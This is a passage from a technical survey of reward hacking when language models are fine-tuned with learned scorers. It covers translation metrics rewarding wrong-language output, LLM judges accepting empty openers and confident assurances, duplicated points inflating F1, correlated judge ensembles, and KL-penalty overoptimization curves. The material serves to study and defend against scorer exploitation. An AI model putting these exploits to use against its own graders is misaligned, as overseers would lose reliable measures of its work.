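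Yan and colleagues tested two repairs on English to German. The first mixed the metric's loss with ordinary training on the human translations:

loss = λ × metric loss + (1 − λ) × loss on human translations

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores on the word-matching metrics stayed stable and scores on the learned metrics rose. The second fix combined BLEURT with another metric. Adding BERTScore prevented the collapse, and adding COMET also raised scores on COMET and one other learned metric by about 14.5 per cent.

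The variety of the output confirms that the hotel reviews disappeared. After training on BLEURT alone, the entropy of the translations, which measures how evenly the output is spread over different sentences, was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. After training on either combination, it was 11.55 bits, which means that practically all 3,003 test sentences had different translations.

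But variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, and all the other evidence of improvement came from automatic metrics. Yan and colleagues point out that their method finds a defect only when metrics disagree. If every metric overrated the same bad translation, all the scores would rise and training would look successful.

### Newer metrics and repeated matches

More recent translation metrics have similar gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) examined xCOMET and MetricX without reference translations, as a designer would have to use them for languages with little translated text. MetricX rates translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was to be translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. A Chinese version with an added clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored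 −2.05, the best of the published examples. Some models trained on these metrics learned to just repeat the source, which could earn a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two different kinds of check. A language detector sets the reward to −25 if the output is in the wrong language. Otherwise the reward is

r = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score.

The word-alignment score pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. It falls if either text contains words without a partner, so it penalises both omissions and additions. With a weight of 20, a drop of 0.1 in alignment is a two-point penalty on the MetricX scale, which is more than the difference between the faulty examples.

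The new term could have introduced its own exploit, because words copied from the source align very well with it. This encourages translations that mix two languages, which the language detector alone didn't reliably identify. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second detector that masks foreign fragments before scoring. Models trained with the full reward outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

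A formula that penalises both omissions and additions can also fail if it counts the same match more than once. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise pairs of answers, and rewarded criticisms that matched a person's. A language model extracted the main points from both and compared them. When the reward was recall, the share of the person's points that the trained model had found, the trained model wrote far too many criticisms because the reward did not penalise extra ones.

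Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also includes precision, the share of the model's points that matched. After long training, the policy began to repeat identical criticisms. Suppose the person made two points, and the model found one of them and added a wrong one. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, just short of the reward, which required an F1 above 0.5. If the model repeats the correct point four more times, five of its six points match. Precision rises to 0.83 and F1 to 0.63, although the criticism contains nothing new. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it checks for repetition first.

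A claim-by-claim fidelity scorer has the same weakness unless it removes duplicates. A rewrite of the clinic's notice could leave out the warning about the rash and recover the lost score by repeating the dose several times.

### Language-model judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges can accept answers with no content, although a capable model should notice a hotel review in place of a translation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to reward answers that matched a reference, but it had been rewarding openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

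Zhao and colleagues then tested ten trivial responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions, so any response a judge accepted was a mistake. They separately measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Trivial responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
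|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as the most robust judge did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty responses, so agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide to robustness. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4 per cent on average and 57.7 per cent in the worst case, while GPT-o1 accepted 6.0 per cent on average and 37.3 per cent in the worst case. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but a designer would need to run the same test on a newer judge before relying on it.

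The last two judges in the table, both trained from Qwen2.5-7B, show how far training can fix this fault. Training on 160,000 graded answers removed most of the problem in Multi-sub RM. For Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences without a solution, all labelled as wrong. None of these matched the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

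Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority verdict from five attempts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error to 50.9 per cent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4 per cent. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compared only the response and the reference, cut the larger model's error on school maths from 87.6 per cent to zero, but its error on general reasoning questions fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

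A simple length rule would reject a one-word rewrite of a medical notice, but longer exploits are harder to exclude. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths, using the model's own answer to "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions filled with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A rewrite that claimed to have preserved every detail might persuade a fidelity judge in the same way.

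### The case for several different scorers

Each of these exploits depended on a particular scorer's errors, so a combination of scorers should be harder to exploit. If two checks each wrongly accept 10 per cent of unfaithful rewrites and their errors are independent, a gate that requires both will accept only 1 per cent. If they make the same errors, it will still accept 10 per cent. Adding a second check can also reject more faithful rewrites. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, two independent checks together reject almost 10 per cent.

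For averaged scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error that remains. If J scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ].

If each scorer's error has variance σ², averaging four scorers with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.25σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.625σ², and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a growing ensemble leads towards the best true reward if its members are unbiased, but that it cannot correct mistakes they share.

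Selection makes the remaining error more important. If v is the variance of the average error, Afrin and Shihab prove that picking the highest-scoring of K candidates overstates its quality on average by at most

√(2 × v × ln K),

apart from any constant offset in the scores, and provided that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one scorer, 2.08 for four scorers with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.32 for four independent ones. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for the four correlated scorers rises to 2.94. A longer search can therefore use up the protection that the extra scorers provided. The proof covers selection from a limited set of candidates. Training may be worse, because the policy changes what it proposes in response to the scores.

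Disagreement between scorers also can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every scorer overrates a rewrite by 0.3. Their scores are the same as they would be if the rewrite were better by 0.3, so no calculation on those scores can separate the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. A rule that flags rewrites on which scorers disagree would therefore miss a text like example D, which both the empathy scorer and the fidelity scorer overrated.

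### How combined scorers performed

Scorers from different companies can still make very similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families the kind of judgement an entailment check requires. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

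Nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to reach 94 per cent. On a second dataset, the majority was right on 77.7 per cent of items and the best judge on 84.2 per cent. On the first dataset, the verdict was wrong in about 9 per cent of the cases where all nine judges agreed.

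Some of these errors may be disputes about the right answer, because the items came from a collection designed to study human disagreement. But Kohli found 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the first dataset, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the models overlap so much. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

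Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from using ensembles of judges to choose among 32 answers to each maths problem. At least one answer was right for about 37 per cent of the test problems. The average score of five judges selected a right answer for 10.0 per cent of problems, against 7.5 per cent for the best single judge, but this difference could be due to chance. The ensemble selected a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and it clearly reduced how much the scores overstated quality. Taking the lowest score or weighting the judges did no better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so right answers were rare and the comparison is weak evidence about stronger systems.

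In training, how the scorers differ seems to matter more than how many there are. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, but neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the members shared some errors. Three copies of an entailment model, each fine-tuned with a different seed, would therefore be a weak defence.

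Even using evaluators from different model families may not prevent exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts replaced their single evaluator with four, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged their log-probabilities for "Yes". The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. All four were fairly small language models answering the same question, so a confident-sounding statement could influence them in the same way.

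The more successful combinations used scorers that worked differently. BERTScore matches tokens, so it gave the hotel review a very low score when BLEURT gave it a high one. Both metrics were built on similar language models, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82 for translations out of English, but a high overall correlation doesn't rule out a large difference in scores for one exploit. Likewise, the language detector in *Mending the Holes* could reject a Korean translation without measuring its quality.

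The comparison isn't controlled, however, because Rentschler and Roberts trained far beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving, while Yan and colleagues' runs were short fine-tuning stages. Longer runs might have produced a translation that both BLEURT and BERTScore overrated.

Designers can choose which scorers to combine by looking at how their weaknesses differ. Cosine similarity changes little when a rewrite reverses an instruction, so an entailment model is a useful addition. Entailment models sometimes accept invented names and numbers, but a program can check these against the source. A second embedding model would probably add much less. Designers should test the combination on rewrites from a policy trained against it, because Roth and colleagues' gate looked sound when it had been used only with the untrained paraphraser.

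Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that finding the errors that all the scorers share requires information from outside the ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts tested the use of such information by including the correct answer in some of their evaluator's prompts. With the answer in 10 per cent of prompts, accuracy remained stable throughout the long run, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The nearest equivalent for rewriting would be to have people check a small share of the policy's rewrites against their sources throughout training, but nobody has yet shown how large that share would need to be.

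## Long training runs, KL penalties and collapse

A policy needs time to find the texts that its scorers overrate, so the length of a training run matters as well as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts's maths model, for example, improved greatly before further training on the same reward ruined it. Designers usually limit this drift with a KL penalty, early stopping, or both.

### What a KL penalty protects

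With the penalty, the reward for rewriting a source text x as y becomes

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the rewrite under the policy, π_start(y | x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own rewrites is the KL divergence, in nats. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy assigns more probability to texts the starting model rarely produced.

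The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, not from the source text. Suppose that 5 per cent of the starting model's replies are generic comfort, and the policy learns to give only those replies, in the same proportions as before. Each is now 20 times as likely, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. That is below the targets Ziegler and colleagues set, which were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Within 10 nats, a policy could switch entirely to a kind of text that the starting model produced once in 22,000 attempts.

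A harmless change can increase the KL penalty more than a harmful one. If a policy always picks one of two equally likely synonyms at 20 places in a notice, its KL divergence from the starting model rises by 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. If it always reverses an instruction that the starting model reversed 2 per cent of the time, the divergence rises by 3.9 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the more general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

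Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy where their reward model was still accurate. In the style tasks, they asked labellers to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. That is reasonable for continuing a story, which can have many acceptable continuations, but a rewrite has to keep the meaning of its source.

### The best policy under the penalty

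The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

It is the starting model with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove this by rewriting the objective as

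average reward − β × KL(π, π_start) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest when π equals π*.

In the earlier worked example, generic comfort scored 0.98 for empathy and 0.30 for fidelity, and the warm, faithful rewrite scored 0.80 and 0.90. With β = 0.1 and no fidelity term, training multiplies the odds of generic comfort over the faithful rewrite by exp(0.18 / 0.1), or about 6. Adding the fidelity score with a weight of 0.5 raises the faithful rewrite's total reward to 0.12 above that of generic comfort, so training multiplies the odds in the faithful rewrite's favour by 3.3.

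The final mixture also depends on how often the starting model wrote each kind of text. The table assumes that it wrote generic comfort 5 per cent of the time and the faithful rewrite the other 95 per cent.

| Strength of penalty | Generic comfort, no fidelity term | Generic comfort, fidelity weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 7% | 4% |
| β = 0.1 | 24% | 1.6% |
| β = 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

A stronger KL penalty only slows the shift towards generic comforting text if the reward has no fidelity term. Adding that term makes the reward favour the right text, so weakening the penalty then helps.

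The penalty is much better at suppressing texts that the starting model almost never wrote. At this fidelity weight, the string of keywords and kind phrases that fooled both scorers has a total reward of 1.43, and the faithful rewrite has 1.25. Suppose the starting model was a million times less likely to write the string than the faithful rewrite. At β = 0.1, training raises the string's odds relative to the faithful rewrite only sixfold, so it remains extremely rare. At β = 0.01, training raises those odds by a factor of 66 million, and the string becomes 66 times as likely as the faithful rewrite. A KL penalty and a fidelity term guard against different failures, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

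Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model trained to avoid toxic language that ends up repeating one nonsensical but harmless sequence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) add in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings such as a weak penalty, the best policy still concentrates on few outputs, so collapse can happen even when the training algorithm works perfectly.

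Extreme scoring errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. For example, if the starting model writes a text with probability e^−100 and a faulty scorer rates it at 1,000, a policy that writes it 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points of average reward for less than one nat of KL divergence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured didn't appear to have such tails, and a score confined to the range from 0 to 1 can't have them. An unbounded logit, like those in the Mandarin chatbot's reward, could have them.

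### Empathetic replies without a fidelity term

*Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents EmpRL, which used a KL penalty and no fidelity term. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter T5 model on human replies from about 25,000 conversations, then trained it with PPO for 1,600 steps at β = 0.2.

Three classifiers rate how strongly a reply reacts emotionally, interprets the speaker's feelings and explores them further, each as absent, weak or strong. The reward is

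r = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where each p is the probability that a classifier assigns to the level it found in the human reply to the same message. The policy therefore earns most by matching the human's empathy, and extra comfort can lower the reward. The reward also can't exceed 1, so the best policy lies within 1/0.2, or 5 nats, of the starting model. Any greater distance would cost more than the reward could repay.

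| Training | Match with human empathy levels | Distinct word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 65.7% | 25.2% | 12.0 |
| KL penalty only | 65.9% | 25.1% | 12.1 |
| Empathy reward only | 68.9% | 29.9% | 14.5 |
| Both | 69.4% | 29.0% | 12.9 |

The penalty kept the replies fluent and barely lowered their empathy scores. The run without it lasted only 600 steps because its perplexity kept rising, so the difference is larger than the table shows. The same classifiers produced the empathy scores and the reward.

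Human raters gave EmpRL 3.73 out of 5 for empathy and 3.79 for relevance to the conversation. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B received 3.20 and 3.47, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received 4.19 and 4.39. Nobody rated T5 before reinforcement learning, so the ratings don't show whether training made the replies more or less relevant. On a separate set of everyday conversations, overlap with human replies fell slightly, from a BLEU score of 18.7 to 17.7, but BLEU is a poor measure when many different replies would be acceptable.

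EmpRL used a strong penalty and a reward with a moderate target, and it had no source text to preserve. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a rewriting model could do without a fidelity term.

### A rewriter that collapsed into "high-five"

Zogaj and colleagues document in detail the collapse of a rewriting policy, even though its reward included a fidelity term. They trained the policy with GRPO and five rewards to make English text harder to translate.

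| Reward | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation difficulty | 1.0 | Five times the drop in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 if cosine similarity to the source is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| Acceptable English, according to a classifier | 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| Length | 0.4 | Highest near the source's length; −2 below half or above twice that length |
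| Grammar checker | 0.2 | 1 − 2 × ln(1 + number of errors), but never below −2 |

Before Zogaj and colleagues adopted the threshold, they used a smooth similarity reward, which led to minimal edits and an earlier collapse. They don't explain why the collapse came sooner, but GRPO's normalisation may have amplified tiny differences between near-copies. They describe the similarity term mainly as a guard against collapse and reward hacking, since faithfulness was "not an explicit objective".

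One of their examples follows a source text through training: "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" The last column gives the average estimated quality of translations from two systems.

| Step | Rewrite | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | The stout's mystique loses its fizz and its reputation goes flat | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | Guinness "gets its mojo whacked" | 0.50 |
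| 2,500 | "Bust a gut – this lowdown's the year Guinness goes flat" | 0.36 |
| 3,000 | "High-five", seven times | 0.27 |

The reward formula helps explain the last row. The drop in quality from 0.57 to 0.27 earns about 1.5 points. If the repeated "high-five" fails the similarity check, it loses 0.4, which leaves 1.1. The rewrite from step 2,000 earns about 0.4 for difficulty and, if it passes the check, another 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so the meaningless text scores higher on these two terms. At seven words, the meaningless text is just over half the length of the source, so it avoids the fixed penalty for length, although it should earn less for length than the rewrite from step 2,000. The difference in length reward or the grammar rewards could have reversed the result, but they evidently didn't stop the policy from producing the meaningless text.

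By step 3,500, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the model's output, while the most common pair in the source texts appeared 29 times. The published training objective includes a KL penalty, but it measures distance from the policy that generated the latest samples, and Zogaj and colleagues don't give its strength. Such a penalty slows each update but doesn't stop drift from building up over thousands of steps.

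They chose the model from step 2,000 instead. Its rewrites lowered average estimated translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48 on the training texts and from 0.74 to 0.54 on a held-out set. Ten German speakers then rated 50 source texts and their rewrites, along with German translations, on a scale from 1 to 100.

| | Translation quality | Naturalness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 56.5 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
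| Rewrite by the starting model | 57.6 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Rewrite by the trained model | 41.3 | 60.0 | 67.1 |

The rewrites clearly became harder to translate, not only into Italian, which was used in training, but also into a language that wasn't. However, the raters saw each rewrite beside its source but didn't judge whether the two meant the same thing. Zogaj and colleagues report no other measure of fidelity and no run without the similarity term.

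One of the showcase rewrites suggests that some meaning had already been lost by step 2,000. The source describes an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people", which the rewrite turns into a shot at "slumming it with the common folk". The original phrase is about selling luxury to ordinary people, whereas the new one is about mixing with them. The difficulty reward can't detect this change because it compares the translation only with the rewrite, never with the source.

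### How true quality peaks and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in a setting where they could compute the "true" reward. A reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people and labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, used PPO to train a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the large model. They found that the true reward closely followed

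R = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The first term raises the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model, and the logarithmic term eventually lowers it. The reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.40, for example, the peak reward is 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. With b = 0.35, the reward reaches its peak of 2.24 at 41 nats. A larger policy started from a better level but peaked at almost the same distance, so using a larger language model for rewriting wouldn't necessarily protect against a weak scorer.

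According to the formula, the reward returns to its starting level when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On these approximations, a run that peaks at step 1,000 will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the true reward. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Their experiments also leave out any mismatch between the large reward model and real people.

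Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write stories that a judge of the same size preferred. The stories' Elo rating from a larger reference judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while their rating from the judge used in training rose. Training with an untrained judge instead gave a slightly higher reference rating by that step, at 542.

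That training judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Raychev and colleagues found that, at every size, such judges were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered directly, but training with the direct judges usually produced better stories. At four billion parameters, stories from the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961. The comparison may favour direct judges, because the reference judge also answered directly, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a designer who picks a fidelity scorer only for its accuracy on existing rewrites could easily pick the wrong one.

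In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the pattern with GRPO. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the score GPT-4o mini gave the same answers rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

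Yang and colleagues slowed the decline by removing a random 30 to 50 per cent of each checklist at every step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. This improved the final score on science questions to about 53 per cent, but stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have given a score 14 points higher.

The amount of data behind a scorer also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

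gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted well. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement, so a designer can't simply copy these budgets into a training run.

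### Choosing when to stop

The training reward does not show when it is best to stop. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the reward averaged 94.8 per cent over the last 200 steps, although the answers had already become much worse. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing the saved model with the best recent rewards on the hardest training examples. This is a finer signal than the average reward, but a policy that exploits the scorer may raise those rewards too.

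Held-out data isn't enough if the measure is wrong. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) compared the usual held-out loss with how often a judge preferred the model's answers, and found that stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse model. It concludes that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor text quality during training, which is too pessimistic for rewriting. Yang and colleagues used a judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, and could afford it because they ran it only every 20 steps. A designer can also run a stronger fidelity scorer periodically, or have people compare a sample of rewrites with their sources.

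A judge that is always too generous by the same amount shifts the whole curve but doesn't move its peak. It becomes misleading when its errors change as the policy changes. Zogaj and colleagues monitored naturalness with the untrained version of the model they were training. That model's average rating rose from 82.0 for the source texts to 87.2 for the chosen model's rewrites, while people's ratings fell from 67.1 to 60.0. The automatic rating did drop steeply later, when the model collapsed, but it didn't show this earlier loss of naturalness.

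Counts of repeated phrases have a similar limitation. At step 2,000, the most common word pair in Zogaj and colleagues' rewrites appeared 30 times, about as often as the top pair in the source texts. The next three were the idioms "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", which appeared 27 or 28 times each, whereas the second most common pair in the source texts appeared 18 times. These counts can help detect collapse, but a policy could reverse an instruction in every notice without changing the counts. A rewriting run therefore needs a separate check of meaning from the beginning.

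A stopping point found for one reward may not suit another. When Zogaj and colleagues estimated difficulty from the source text alone, they kept the model from step 3,500. At that same step, their main model was repeating "high high". The source-text-only model wrote very long sentences and did not lower the estimated quality of actual translations.

Picking the saved model with the best score also tends to overstate how good that model is. Suppose a designer saves 30 models and checks 100 rewrites from each, and every model's true rate of preserving meaning is 80 per cent. The highest score would be about 88 per cent by chance alone. The designer should therefore test the chosen model again on source texts that weren't used to choose it.
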